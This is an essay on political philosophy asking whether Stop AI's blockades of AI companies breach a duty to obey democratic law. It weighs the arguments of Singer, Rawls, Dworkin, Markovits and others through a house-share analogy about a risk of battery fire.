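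### When voters know little about a danger

Estlund accepts that a democracy whose voters were mostly selfish and uninformed wouldn't have the reliability its authority depends on. He refuses to lower the standard just because people may fail to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good deal of data showing that citizens of large democracies are ill-informed about politics, and evidence that they often reason in ways that protect their existing loyalties. Estlund thinks such findings don't prove that citizens decide badly. He points out that parents do poorly in surveys about raising healthy children, and may still make good decisions for their own.

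Condorcet's theorem about majorities doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters don't judge independently, because they persuade each other and hear the same news, and nobody knows whether the second assumption holds for a new technical danger. Estlund doesn't rest his theory on the theorem.

A better test is whether the whole decision-making process works, including the parts where experts speak. Jurors in a poisoning case don't need to know any chemistry, because a toxicologist explains it to them and the other side can call another toxicologist. Voters and legislators could learn about AI in much the same way, from public hearings, independent tests and critics who are free to publish. If nearly everything they knew about an AI system came from the company selling it, the process would be more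 like a trial with witnesses for only one side. A protester who could show this would have a serious argument that the decision lacked authority, and a much better one than that most people don't understand computers.

The severity of the mistakes matters too. A procedure that is right nine times out of ten is much better than chance, but that is little reassurance if the one wrong decision kills everyone. For a danger like this, the procedure would have to be good at avoiding the worst errors, and a high average accuracy wouldn't show that it is.

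Even if a democracy failed this test on AI, the protesters would still have to answer Estlund's question about what makes them the boss. The failure also would not extend to every other law, because voters who understand nothing about AI can still understand a rule about forecourts.

### How much does democracy add?

The legal philosopher Kevin Walton argues that democracy is at most part of the case for political obligation. The theories in this section give him a good deal of support, since none of them derives a duty to obey from equal votes alone. Viehoff's theory requires that citizens have an urgent reason to settle on common rules and a relationship worth protecting. Marmor's requires institutions that generally decide well, and Estlund's adds a duty to help prevent a humanitarian disaster.

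A simple example suggests they are right not to try. Suppose the people on Nadia's street invite her to a meeting to vote on when everybody should go to bed. They each have one vote, they discuss it politely, and midnight wins. Nadia plainly has no duty to be in bed by twelve. The vote was as fair as the one about parking in Owen's yard, but the neighbours had no need to decide her bedtime together. A fair procedure can't create a duty to obey unless people already have some reason to decide the matter as a group.

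Singer, Waldron and Christiano can all accept this, since each assumes that people have something to settle. Democracy may still be essential to the case for a duty to obey. If one resident had seized the house and announced that cars could park in the yard, Owen would have had much less reason to leave the gate open, even if the residents badly needed a rule about parking. But the example does mean that nobody can show a protester had a duty to obey a law just by pointing out that it was made democratically.

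### If there is no general duty to obey

Many philosophers, including Simmons, conclude that people have no general duty to obey the law. Killing and stealing would still be wrong without such a duty. *The Authority of Law in the Circumstances of Politics* quotes Raz's remark that people with no duty to obey may still have reason to do so, because "disobedience will do more harm than good". Nadia may cross the forecourt, but that doesn't settle what protesters may do at OpenAI's doors.

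Part of the complaint against Owen also remains valid. If ten strangers are camping in a clearing, with no votes and no rules, and one chains the only gate because he thinks cars will damage the ground, the others can object that he has decided for all of them. People have a reason not to impose their will on others that doesn't depend on any law, and it counts against a protester who physically keeps someone from going to work. It may count even more heavily against a company that puts people's lives at risk without asking them. So a protester can accept this reason and use it against OpenAI, but that wouldn't entitle her to ignore it herself.

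The other remaining consideration is the effect of disobedience. A blockade that gets attention may encourage other groups to block doors, including groups whose causes the AI protesters would hate. It may take up police time or make people less willing to accept decisions they dislike. It may also persuade the public to take a neglected danger seriously. Nadia's walk has none of these effects, and the chain on OpenAI's closed offices probably had few.

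Without a general duty to obey, critics of the blockades can't say that the protesters did wrong simply by breaking a democratic law. Critics who appeal to the effects need evidence about what a particular blockade did. They can leave the effects aside if they argue instead that the protesters imposed their will on other people, but then they have to show that the blockade kept somebody out.

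## Does the duty cover trespass law when the protest is about AI?

Someone who accepts a duty to obey democratic law may still doubt that it has much to do with a blockade of OpenAI. Stop AI's members don't object to trespass law, and most of them would presumably call the police if strangers chained their front doors shut. They also can't protest by breaking a law about AGI instead, because there isn't one. Existing laws on frontier AI put duties on companies, so individual protesters can't break them.

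Protesters who blockade AI companies practice what philosophers call indirect disobedience, which means breaking a law one accepts to protest something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* contrasts this with direct disobedience, in which people break the very law they oppose, as Rosa Parks did when she kept her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery. Black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in a city that required segregation were also practicing direct disobedience.

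The contrast is a little less clear than it sounds, because police often charged the students with trespass too. In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), the Supreme Court reversed the trespass convictions of ten young people who had refused to leave a store's lunch counter, because a city ordinance required the store to segregate. The students' disobedience was still direct, because the authorities used trespass law to enforce segregation against them. Stop AI's members disobey indirectly, since nobody uses trespass law to make them help build AGI.

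### When there is no law to break

Abe Fortas, a Supreme Court justice who wrote about the protests of the 1960s, had some sympathy for direct disobedience, since a court might find that the disobeyed law was invalid. He had none for indirect disobedience, which he thought was a form of warfare against society. The philosopher Marshall Cohen, in *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy*, replies that a government can do serious wrong without passing a law that anyone could disobey, for example by failing to pass one that is needed. The civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy trespassed because the government had not enacted an adequate programme against poverty, which left him no law to disobey directly. Stop AI is likewise protesting the absence of a law.

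Brownlee gives further examples of laws that people can't, or shouldn't, protest against by breaking them in *Expert Report* (2023), which she wrote for the trials of two climate protesters in British Columbia. A same-sex couple can't marry illegally where the law doesn't recognise such marriages. If the penalty for sexual assault were death, nobody could decently protest against that penalty by committing one. She also points out that people can't directly disobey a law that doesn't apply to them. So even if Congress passed an act licensing companies to build AGI, Stop AI's members would still have to break some other law in protest.

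These examples show that indirect disobedience is sometimes the only kind available, but not that it is permissible. People with no suitable law to break can still march, write and vote, and the police had offered to let the protesters at OpenAI use the pavement. Cohen thinks the duty to obey a law lapses when someone solemnly believes that the law deeply violates the constitution or the principles behind it, but hardly anyone believes that about trespass law. He justifies indirect disobedience by the depth of the wrong it protests against. Such a wrong may be a good reason to break trespass law despite the duty to obey it, but it doesn't explain why there would be no duty.

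### Two versions of the objection

Suppose that in the house with the walled yard, Max rebuilds old car batteries in his room. Leila has read about battery fires and thinks one could kill all ten residents in their sleep. The residents have never voted on batteries, but they have voted unanimously that nobody may block the stairs. One morning Leila sits down on the stairs outside Max's door and won't let him past.

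The others might complain that she has broken the rule about stairs, and also that she has overruled the house, which was content to let Max carry on. People who call AI blockades undemocratic tend to treat these two complaints as one, but the complaints depend on different premises.

According to the trespass version of the objection, citizens owe obedience to any valid law a democracy makes, a democracy made the law of trespass, and the blockaders broke it. This argument doesn't depend on whether legislators had ever heard of AI, and it would apply equally to someone who blocked a door to protest about parking.

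The AI version of the argument is that the public has chosen, through its representatives, to let AI development continue, and that the blockaders are trying to overrule that choice. This requires evidence that the public made such a choice and that the blockade was an attempt to overrule it, not just to change people's minds. It doesn't require that anyone broke the law. A billionaire who stopped AI development by buying up all the chips might break no law, but people could still object that he had decided for everyone.

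### Do the arguments for obedience reach trespass law?

Singer, Waldron and Christiano mostly have in mind people who reject the decision they disobey, as Owen did when he voted against parking and then prevented it. Leila, however, voted for the rule about stairs and would vote for it again.

This makes Singer's main complaint harder to bring against Leila. Owen took back the power to decide about the yard, whereas Leila wants an exception to a rule she relies on every day, not the power to decide about the stairs. That is unfair in the same way as not paying her share of the repairs. Unlike Nadia's walk across an empty forecourt, it also burdens someone else, because Max can't get out.

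Singer seems to pass over this complaint. In *Ends and Means*, the chapter of *Practical Ethics* on illegal protest, he discusses people who break the law because the normal democratic channels aren't working, such as those who blockaded the road to the site of a proposed dam on the Franklin river in Australia. He says such protesters don't need a reason strong enough to override the duty to obey a democratic decision, since they are trying to restore democratic decision-making. That is a good answer for the decision about the dam, but the law against blocking the road is presumably a democratic decision too, and the protesters broke it. Singer could fairly reply that the duty to obey a traffic law isn't very strong. He does think there are general reasons to obey any law, and that a good enough end can justify some risk of weakening obedience to law.

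Waldron's argument starts from disagreement. Leila shares her housemates' judgement that the stairs should be clear, so she isn't disregarding it, but they probably disagree with her about exceptions. Most of them would allow one for carrying out an injured person, and few would allow one for anybody worried about batteries. In the same way, Stop AI accepts a law of trespass but not its actual limits. The law already has an exception for emergencies, the necessity defence, and courts decide who qualifies. A protester who relies on her own, wider exception puts her judgement in place of other people's, though on a question that legislators may never have considered.

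Christiano's argument applies most easily, because it covers whatever a democracy decides unless the decision itself violates public equality. A decision that violates it loses only its own authority. The students at the lunch counter could say that the segregation they defied had no authority over them, so they had no duty to outweigh. Stop AI's disobedience is indirect, so even if its members proved that some decision about AI violated public equality, they would be free to ignore only that decision. They would still have a duty to obey trespass law and would need a reason strong enough to outweigh it.

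If there is a duty to obey democratic law, it seems to cover the blockaders. Its weight depends on what they do. Sitting in a doorway for ten minutes breaks the same rule as chaining the doors of a busy office for a week, but it disrupts other people much less. Brownlee suggests that, other things being equal, committing a minor offence is a milder choice than breaching an injunction, which can look like a challenge to the court's authority. If she is right, Reichstadter's alleged breach of a judge's order needs a better justification than his colleagues' sit-ins.

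### Would they say the same about abortion clinics?

Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, blocked the doors of abortion clinics because its members believed abortion was murder. Many people who sympathise with Stop AI would want the police to clear a clinic blockade at once. Brownlee reports that some judges treat civil disobedience as worse than ordinary crime because protesters claim a licence to break laws that other people keep.

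Singer sees no inconsistency in supporting one blockade and opposing another. In *Practical Ethics* he argues that Operation Rescue was wrong about abortion, not about civil disobedience. If abortion really were equivalent to murder, he writes, "we all ought to be out there blocking the doors". He thinks no simple rule can separate justified from unjustified disobedience without judging whether the cause is right. Stop AI's members can likewise say that they would join a blockade of an abortion clinic if they believed abortion was equivalent to murder.

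That clears them of hypocrisy, but it doesn't give them much to say to a fellow citizen who disagrees about AI. She has causes of her own but doesn't blockade other people's doorways, and they are telling her that they may because their cause is right. Brownlee answers the judges by saying that the cause matters enormously, and that a protester with a consistent commitment to justice won't break the law without a sufficient reason. Operation Rescue's members would have described themselves the same way. I think Brownlee's reply explains why some protesters act rightly, but not how people who disagree about the cause could all follow it.

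The protesters would do better to claim a permission they could extend to everyone. They might say that anybody with a grave complaint may peacefully block a door for a short time, then go quietly when the police come. They would have to accept this from opponents of abortion as well. They could still object to most clinic blockades without judging the cause, because a patient who misses an appointment may be badly harmed, and blocking an office that is closed on a Saturday carries no such risk. They could also point out that Congress passed a law in 1994 specifically against physically blocking access to clinics, so people who blockade clinics now are defying a decision about their own kind of protest. No one has shown that legislators gave the same thought to blockades of AI companies.

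It isn't clear how much lawbreaking by protesters a country could withstand. Cohen passes on Gandhi's warning that people should use lawbreaking sparingly, like a surgeon's knife, or else the public will stop distinguishing between protesters with deep grievances and people who want publicity. Singer is less worried about countries where the habit of obeying democratic decisions is well established, which he compares to mature plants that can take rougher treatment than seedlings. On either view, a permission to break the law that works when a dozen people use it might not work if every group with a cause used it.

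### Has the public decided to let AI development continue?

By October 2026, California law required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York had passed a similar law that would take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act put further duties on the makers of the most capable models. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. None of these measures stopped companies from trying to build AGI.

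The AI version of the objection treats this legal permission as the public's choice, but something can be legal for several reasons. Legislators may have considered a ban and rejected it. They may have compromised, as California seems to have done when its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one the next year. Or they may never have thought about it. Leila's housemates haven't chosen to live with batteries if they don't know that Max has any. If she has explained the danger at two meetings and they went on to discuss the bins, it is harder for her to say that they haven't decided.

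Both California bills dealt with how companies should manage the risks of AI, and neither proposed a ban on AGI, so neither put Stop AI's main demand to a vote. Legislatures have, however, passed laws about the most dangerous systems and left companies free to build them, which is some evidence of a decision to allow this, at least for now. In the United States, it is much weaker evidence than a vote in Congress on a ban would be.

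A defender of the AI version could answer that the public also makes a choice when it passes no law. In a free country people may do what the law doesn't forbid, and anyone who wants to forbid something has to win a vote first. That seems right about what OpenAI may legally do. But in that sense the public has "chosen" to allow AGI only as it has chosen to allow every other activity that no law mentions. Blockaders who defy a choice like that show less disregard for their fellow citizens than Owen did for the nine people who had voted with him on the exact question.

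### Does it matter that OpenAI is a private company?

The walkout sign "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" suggests an argument that the blockaders could use. OpenAI's managers decided to build AGI, and other citizens had no vote on it. People who block OpenAI's doors interfere with a business plan, whereas Owen overruled a majority. Pressuring a business also isn't undemocratic in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that boycotts can count as coercive because of what they cost businesses, yet few people would say that customers who boycott a bakery wrong the electorate.

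The obvious reply is that the majority also decided the rules about property. Those rules determine who may enter a building, and they let people boycott or picket a business they dislike but not chain its doors. When OpenAI calls the police, it relies on a right that the law gives everyone, including Stop AI's members in their own homes.

This reply is sound, but it supports only the trespass version. A law that lets OpenAI lock its doors isn't a vote for AGI, just as a rule that Max controls who comes into his room isn't a vote for batteries. Anyone who says the blockaders defied the public's choice about AI has to find that choice outside property law.

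The lunch counters belonged to private companies too. Where no ordinance required segregation, a shop that refused to serve black customers was relying on its ordinary right to turn people away, until Congress barred most restaurants from refusing customers because of their race in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. So a majority can change what owners are allowed to do, and a protest at a company's premises can be a way of asking the majority to do that. The students were asking for much less than Stop AI is, since a restaurant that serves everyone can stay in business, while a company whose purpose is to build AGI can't continue its main work under a ban. But in both cases the protesters wanted a new law, so they needed to persuade legislators as well as the company whose premises they occupied.

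## Is a blockade an appeal to the majority or an attempt to coerce it?

Leila may be sitting on the stairs outside Max's door because she wants the other residents to come out, find her there and ask what is so frightening about car batteries. Or she may want to stop Max from going out to buy more of them, whatever the others think. In the first case she will fail unless she changes some minds, but in the second she can succeed just by staying where she is.

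Singer thinks coercing the majority is much harder to justify than appealing to it. In *Practical Ethics* he says people can break the law to inform the majority, to show politicians how strongly many voters feel, to draw attention to something that officials have been deciding on their own, or to ask for a second look at a hasty decision. He finds this easy to justify once legal means have failed, because the protesters leave the decision to the majority. People who try to coerce the majority are rejecting majority rule, and he sees no acceptable alternative to it. He would allow coercion only against something appalling, such as a genocide that voters had approved.

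Singer looks for three signs that protesters respect democracy: they stay nonviolent, they don't resist the police, and they accept the legal penalty. He allows that their protests will cost money, since someone has to pay for the police who carry them away.

His classic case is the blockade of the road to the Franklin dam site. The protesters obstructed the work, so Singer can't think that physical obstruction is always coercion. The test seems to be how they could win. Police arrested more than a thousand people there in the summer of 1982–83, but construction stopped only after Australians elected a federal government that had promised to prevent the dam and the High Court upheld its power to do so.

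The case is more complicated than Singer suggests. In a 1981 referendum, Tasmanians could choose between two dams but couldn't reject both, and about a third of them wrote "No Dams" on their ballots. That fits Singer's idea of democratic channels that aren't working. But the next year Tasmanians elected a state government committed to building the dam, so the blockaders were appealing to a national majority against a local one.

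Still, the example suggests a rough test. Suppose the majority notices a protest, understands it and isn't persuaded. The protesters were coercing the majority if they get what they want anyway, and appealing to it if they don't.

The climate activists whom Singer defended in a 2022 Project Syndicate article pass this test easily. They glued themselves to the frame of a Constable and threw soup at a van Gogh, choosing paintings with glass over them, and neither act could have stopped an oil company. A prosecutor had distinguished such activists from the suffragettes, who slashed paintings, on the grounds that the suffragettes had no vote, whereas modern Britain is an established democracy. Singer replied that climate change will hurt the young and the unborn most, and that they have no voice in that democracy either.

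AI protesters could say the same about children, who can't vote and would die with everyone else. But most of the known blockaders are adults who can vote, and people who expect AI to cure diseases also claim to speak for children. Singer's reply gives protesters a reason to make the majority think about people without votes, but it doesn't show what those people would have chosen.

### Disobedience as a kind of speech

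In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compares civil disobedience to public speech. Protesters address the majority's sense of justice, and they accept punishment to convince strangers that they are sincere. He writes of civil disobedience that "while it may warn and admonish, it is not itself a threat". He adds that interfering with other people's civil liberties makes an act harder to recognise as an appeal. He uses the term "militants" for people who have given up on the majority's sense of justice and use disruption to force society in the right direction. Rawls thinks militants are sometimes justified, but they need a different defence.

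His theory is for societies that are already nearly just. In such a society, he thinks civil disobedience is usually justified only under three conditions:

1. The injustice is substantial and clear, as when a government stops a minority from voting or practising its religion.
2. The protesters have made legal appeals in good faith and the majority has ignored them, though they needn't have tried everything.
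3. Groups with equally good complaints coordinate, so that they don't all break the law at once.

The AI protesters have most trouble meeting Rawls's requirement that the injustice be clear. He excludes most disputes about economic policy from civil disobedience because people have to settle them with theories, statistics and "plain hunch". The protesters' case depends on the probability that a future AI system will kill everyone, which nobody can check the way anyone can check whether a government has taken away somebody's vote.

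Rawls calls his conditions presumptions, and many philosophers think this one is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may reasonably protest in defence of other values, including security. Kiesewetter argues in *Klimaaktivismus als ziviler Ungehorsam* that climate policy can be a serious and clear injustice even though it doesn't discriminate against anyone or take away a basic liberty. This argument is more convincing for climate change, where scientists broadly agree about the harm, than for AI, where experts disagree about whether there will be any.

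Kiesewetter also doubts that protest has to be purely symbolic. People who sit in front of a train carrying nuclear waste make their point so forcefully because they also stop the train. Kiesewetter counts such interference as civil disobedience as long as it serves the message and stays nonviolent. This seems right, and it means that we can't classify a blockade just by asking whether it blocked anything.

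### Is extinction an injustice or a bad policy?

In 1983 Ronald Dworkin gave a talk in Bonn about people who were breaking the law to protest new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. He wanted a theory that people could use even if they disagreed about the missiles, so he sorted protests by the kind of conviction behind them.

Some people disobey because the law requires them to do something their conscience forbids. Before the American Civil War, a northerner might have refused to hand over an escaped slave. Others disobey because the majority is treating a minority unjustly, as the civil rights protesters did. The missile protesters mostly objected that the policy was dangerously stupid for everyone, including its supporters.

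Dworkin also distinguished between persuasive means of protest, which protesters use to make the majority listen to an argument, and non-persuasive means, which make a policy so expensive or inconvenient that the majority gives it up without changing its mind. He thought non-persuasive means could sometimes be justified against injustice, but were very hard to justify against a policy that is merely unwise, because a majority is entitled to judge its own interests.

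The extinction argument looks very similar to the argument against the missiles. A system that killed everyone would kill the majority too, so the protesters are telling the majority that it has misjudged a danger to itself. On Dworkin's view, they may try to persuade the majority but shouldn't try to coerce it.

The protesters wouldn't have a better argument if they appealed to conscience, since nobody is ordering them to build anything. An engineer at OpenAI who refused to work on a model could appeal to conscience, but she would be risking her job rather than breaking the law.

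The protesters have a better chance if they appeal to justice. A factory owner who poisons a river to save money wrongs the people downstream, and the protesters can say that AI companies are likewise risking other people's lives for profit. If the public has never agreed to that risk, their complaint is about justice as much as prudence. The complaint is weaker if voters have considered and accepted the risk, although children and people abroad would still not have agreed to it.

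Stop AI makes other complaints that are clearly about justice, for example that companies train their models on the work of writers and artists without permission. But a protester can't use one complaint to justify force in support of a different one. If artists deserve payment, that may justify pressuring OpenAI to pay them, but not pressuring it to shut down.

People who blockade abortion clinics, as Operation Rescue did, believe that the law lets some human beings kill others, which is clearly a complaint of injustice. If Dworkin's theory depends on the type of conviction protesters hold and not on whether it is true, they have a better claim to use non-persuasive means than AI protesters who think everyone is making a terrible mistake.

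Norman (1986), in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, liked Dworkin's idea of sorting protests by conviction but rejected his conclusion about the missiles. Dworkin does seem to rely too heavily there on the distinction between justice and policy. A person who thinks the government is about to get her children killed is unlikely to care whether that counts as unjust or unwise. But she can accept Dworkin's point about means. If the danger threatens everyone equally, everyone has the same claim to decide how to respond.

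### A right to go on arguing

On the views so far, protesters need a good cause, or at least the right kind of cause. David Lefkowitz argues that people can have a moral right to disobey in protest even when they are mistaken. Pizzato (2018), in *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law*, explains how he combines this with a duty to obey:

1. People have a right not to suffer injury through other people's negligence, and nobody can protect that right alone.
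2. So everyone has a duty to support a legal system that protects it.
3. People disagree about how the system should work, and giving some people's judgement less weight than others' would deny that they are equals.
4. So citizens of an effective liberal democracy have a duty to obey its laws.
5. But they also have a right to take part in politics, and lawful methods don't always let them do so effectively.
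6. So the best rules for political argument would also permit what Lefkowitz calls public disobedience.

The fifth step is partly about luck. Suppose Leila does get to raise the batteries at a house meeting, but hers is the last item, it is nearly midnight and two of her friends have gone to bed. She loses narrowly. Everyone had an equal vote, but with another half hour she might have won. Lefkowitz thinks a right to participate should reduce the effect of such luck as far as it can without stopping the state from working. Leila can get the extra half hour by sitting on the stairs the next morning.

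He limits the right to protesters who sincerely believe in the change they want. That change must respect everyone's individual rights, but justice needn't require it. A ban on building AGI would probably qualify as a reasonable aim, as would many aims that AI protesters oppose. He also thinks the state may penalize protesters who exercise the right, but not punish them as wrongdoers.

Pizzato accepts that public disobedience can make participation more effective, but doesn't see why that gives anyone a right to it. People who have a duty to obey can't escape it just by pointing out that disobedience would be useful. Owen might have argued more effectively by refusing to hand over the meeting's minutes until he got his way, but that wouldn't have given him a right to do it. Pizzato suggests two ways Lefkowitz could repair his argument. First, he could say that protesters sometimes carry out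 their duty by disobeying, because the duty is really to support a system that protects people's rights, and a protest may improve a system that isn't doing so. That would work in some cases but wouldn't establish a general right. Second, he could say that the value of public disobedience always outweighs the value of obeying. That would establish the right, but he would need to defend the claim separately.

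A short, peaceful protest may often outweigh a minor offence, but it is hard to believe that protest always does, since some protests add very little to a debate and cause a lot of trouble. Lefkowitz defends disobedience as a way to continue a debate, so the right he describes doesn't cover protesters who want to settle the matter themselves.

### Getting an issue onto the agenda

Markovits (2005) argues in *Democratic Disobedience* that disobedience can repair a democracy. He compares a country to a person who has decided to eat out and stops thinking about what the restaurant will cost. That is usually sensible, because nobody can constantly reconsider every plan. But sometimes she ought to reconsider, and it takes an unwelcome shock to make her do it. Democracies also need committees, coalitions and compromises that make policies hard to reopen, but these sometimes keep in place policies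 that citizens have never really considered or wouldn't choose now.

Markovits calls this a democratic deficit. It can arise when a policy slowly turns into a different one without anyone paying attention. A country that has always let companies write whatever software they like may find that it has let them build AGI. A deficit can also arise when a determined group blocks a proposal. For many years, Southern Democrats used their control of the House Rules Committee to keep civil rights bills from reaching a vote. If AI companies spent enough on elections to keep a popular bill from reaching a vote, that would also be a democratic deficit.

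But Markovits says that a majority's preference for a change doesn't by itself show a democratic deficit, even if the change isn't adopted, so Stop AI needs more than its polls to show one. A deficit typically arises when a proposal has significant public support but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest doesn't change this.

Markovits's main example is the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In the early 1960s its leaders rejected lawbreaking because they thought it would be undemocratic to force a minority view on the government. Markovits thinks they overlooked that the public had never properly debated nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the campaign did endorse nonviolent direct action. It didn't stop the missiles from being deployed, but the Labour Party fought the 1983 election on a promise to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, and lost badly,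 while the Conservative government had to defend its policy in public. Markovits counts this as a success because the country had finally debated the issue.

Unlike Singer, Markovits distinguishes between forcing the public to adopt a policy, which protesters may never do, and forcing it to reconsider one, which they may sometimes do. Leila might refuse to leave the stairs until Max gets rid of the batteries, or until the residents hold a meeting about them. If she wants a meeting, she has to get up when they hold one, even if they vote for Max. Markovits thinks Dworkin overlooked protests that only force reconsideration, because Dworkin assumed that people who protest against an unwise policy have to justify their protest by how unwise the policy is.

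This is probably the best defence of a blockade that doesn't rely on being right about AI, but it was stronger in October 2024 than two years later. When Stop AI announced its first sit-in, neither major American party was proposing to ban AGI, and few voters had heard anyone argue for a ban. By November 2026, the subject had reached state legislatures and street protests in many cities. If the blockades helped to start that public argument, they also helped to weaken this defence. Congress still hadn't voted on a ban, but a proposal can fail to reach a vote because its supporters haven't convinced enough people, and Markovits would call that a defeat.

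### What Stop AI says it wants

Stop AI's published reasons support both answers. In an undated proposal, Stop AI says its protests are meant to "raise awareness, among the general public" of what the companies are building. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Stop AI's website says nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate. Stop AI has to persuade people to get that cooperation.

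The proposal cites research by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist, on campaigns in which at least 3.5 per cent of a population protested peacefully. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, and Stop AI says that with this many it could stop AI development. But the research is about overthrowing tyrannical governments, and 3.5 per cent is far from a majority. If 12 million people forced a ban on 330 million who didn't want it, that would be coercion on a huge scale. Stop AI can avoid this conclusion only by relying on polls showing that most Americans already agree. The proposal also calls the American government "tyrannical" for failing to protect people from AI, which sounds like one of Rawls's militants, but it adds that the group would prefer friendly relations with governments.

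Stop AI also points to Just Stop Oil, which blocked roads in Britain, and says that its barricades pressured Parliament into ending new oil and gas licences. But the Labour Party promised in its manifesto to end them and then won the 2024 election. If the roadblocks influenced that promise, they did so through the voters, so the example supports appealing to the majority more than it supports pressuring Parliament.

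Other passages are about prevention. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the organiser hopes a court win would let the group block entrances "to our heart's content", or at least until OpenAI stops causing increasing harm. According to the proposal, if AGI may be only a year or two away, people must do "everything possible, short of violence, to stop it now". Someone who believes this has no reason to stop blockading after Congress has debated the issue and voted no.

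Stop AI also doesn't seem to want an open debate. It demands a new federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and says the most important qualification for the agency's members is believing that nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling AGI. Markovits thinks disobedience is most democratic when protesters reopen a question without insisting on the answer, but Stop AI would make its answer a qualification for serving on the agency.

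Most protesters want both to be heard and to win. Outsiders can't see which motive was stronger at a particular blockade, and different people at the same blockade may have had different motives. But outsiders can see how long the protesters stayed, whom they stopped and what would have made them leave.

### Three ways to block a door

Four people sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance and stayed for about two and a half hours, until the police took them away. The authorities decided when the blockade ended, so the protesters never had much control over the company. If a blockade like this persuades nobody outside the company, the employees are back at work the next morning. Singer finds this kind of civil disobedience easy to justify, provided that legal means have really failed, and Lefkowitz would probably say the protesters had a right to it. Rawls might still object that the injustice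 isn't clear enough.

Whether a sit-in feels like an appeal depends partly on what the people inside have reason to fear. Goldman reports that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to its offices and "murder people". Stop AI says it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does. But an employee who remembers that day may not see four strangers at the door as fellow citizens with an argument, so the protesters have reason to make their intentions very clear.

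A padlocked chain keeps everyone out until somebody cuts it, even if the protesters have left, and it could trap people in a fire. Protesters who sit in a doorway have to stay there to block it, where passers-by can see them and argue with them. On a busy Monday, a chain would show that the protesters wanted to keep employees out at least as much as they wanted to talk to them. But the February 2025 blockade was on a Saturday, when the office was closed, so the chain was more of a symbolic gesture. The blockade looked more coercive than the sit-in at Anthropic but may well have coerced fewer people. The protesters' refusal to move to the pavement still counts against them, because they could have made the same appeal there legally.

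A sustained campaign can be coercive even if each day of it looks like an appeal. Suppose four people block a company's only entrance for two and a half hours each weekday, with a different four each day. Twenty people could then close the entrance for about 12 hours of a 40-hour week. Each of them would be peaceful, go quietly with the police and accept the penalty, so all of Singer's signs would be present. Yet the group could seriously damage the company's work without persuading any voters. Stop AI's 2024 plan to keep returning to OpenAI's gate was a small version of such a campaign.

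However, coercing a company isn't the same as coercing a majority. A campaign threatens the public's decision only if it could stop a company from doing what voters have chosen to allow, and no AI blockade has come close to that. The charge of coercing the majority therefore fits Stop AI's stated aims much better than its actions.

A protester who wants to appeal to the majority rather than coerce it should leave when the police ask, or soon after, and choose a time and place where she stops few people from doing anything urgent. She should also be able to name a decision that would end her campaign even if it went against her. Stop AI sometimes meets the first two conditions, but it hasn't named such a decision and, given its members' beliefs, probably can't.

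### More than an equal share of attention

A critic can accept all this and still object to the short sit-in. Suppose Leila isn't coercing anyone and only wants the house to talk about batteries. Another resident wants it to talk about the damp in the bathroom, and has left a polite note on the fridge. Everyone will talk about batteries at breakfast. Leila has one vote like the rest, but she has gained more influence over what people think about before they vote, and she got it by breaking a rule that the other resident kept.

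A blockade can also draw more attention than lawful protest. Many more people took part in the lawful protest outside Anthropic than in the sit-in, but KQED's headline was about the four who were arrested. Attention is limited, so if lawbreakers get more of it, people with equally serious worries who obey the law get less. Singer's argument for obedience depends on nobody taking more than an equal share of power, and influence over what the public discusses is a kind of power.

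The usual reply is that attention was never equal. OpenAI can pay for advertising and lobbyists, and its chief executive can get an interview whenever he likes, while Stop AI struggles to get reporters to a press conference. A sit-in may do no more than slightly narrow this gap in influence. Democracy entitles people to an equal vote but not to an equal audience. A newspaper columnist, for example, doesn't wrong her readers by reaching more people than they do.

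This is a good reply to OpenAI, but a weaker one to the resident worried about damp. She has no lobbyists either, and Leila has pushed her further down the agenda. The columnist also didn't get her readers by blocking anyone's way. Protesters can say that anybody may get attention the same way if they accept a few hours in custody and perhaps a conviction. But an arrest is a much smaller risk for a retired teacher than for an immigrant whose visa depends on a clean record.

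Rawls's third condition addresses this problem. He thought the public could only take in so much disobedient protest at once, and that groups with equally good claims should agree to take turns. Nobody has ever organised such a rota, and groups as different as Stop AI and Operation Rescue probably wouldn't agree on one. But a protester can ask whether she would accept every group with an equally serious worry, and as little access to the news, taking as much public attention as she plans to take. A two-hour sit-in once or twice a year might pass this test, but a weekly blockade would not, because other groups would soon have to block doors too if they wanted to be heard.

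## Does a risk of human extinction outweigh the duty?

Suppose the residents give Leila her meeting, listen carefully and vote nine to one to let Max carry on rebuilding car batteries. She still thinks a fire could kill all ten of them. If she sits down on the stairs again, she has to argue that the danger is serious enough to outweigh the vote, because she has already had the hearing she wanted.

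Proceduralists think a decision binds people because they reached it fairly, not because it is correct. But they accept exceptions, and Singer gives the clearest example. He doubts that a majority would ever vote for genocide. If one did, he writes in *Practical Ethics*, feeling bound by the vote would carry respect for majority rule "to absurd lengths", and people could use "virtually any means likely to be effective" against it. He thinks this concedes very little in practice, because genocide is so extreme. But once there is one exception, people will ask which other evils are bad enough to count, and who decides.

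Activists have claimed the exception for very different causes. Gary Leber, a director of the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue, wrote that Americans had destroyed four times as many people since 1973 as Hitler did. Ronnie Lee, who helped found the Animal Liberation Front in Britain, said that humans had "set up a Reich" over the other animals. Many supporters of each man would have wanted the police to stop the other's supporters. Singer points out that many animal activists support legal abortion, and many opponents of abortion see nothing wrong with experiments on animals.

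Singer says "we must decide for ourselves" when the duty is outweighed, because society has already used its method of settling the dispute and the majority can't be the judge in its own case. He doesn't think this makes the answer arbitrary, since people can give better or worse arguments. By his arguments, activists could justifiably break into a laboratory if nothing else would stop its experiments on monkeys, but they couldn't justifiably blockade an abortion clinic.

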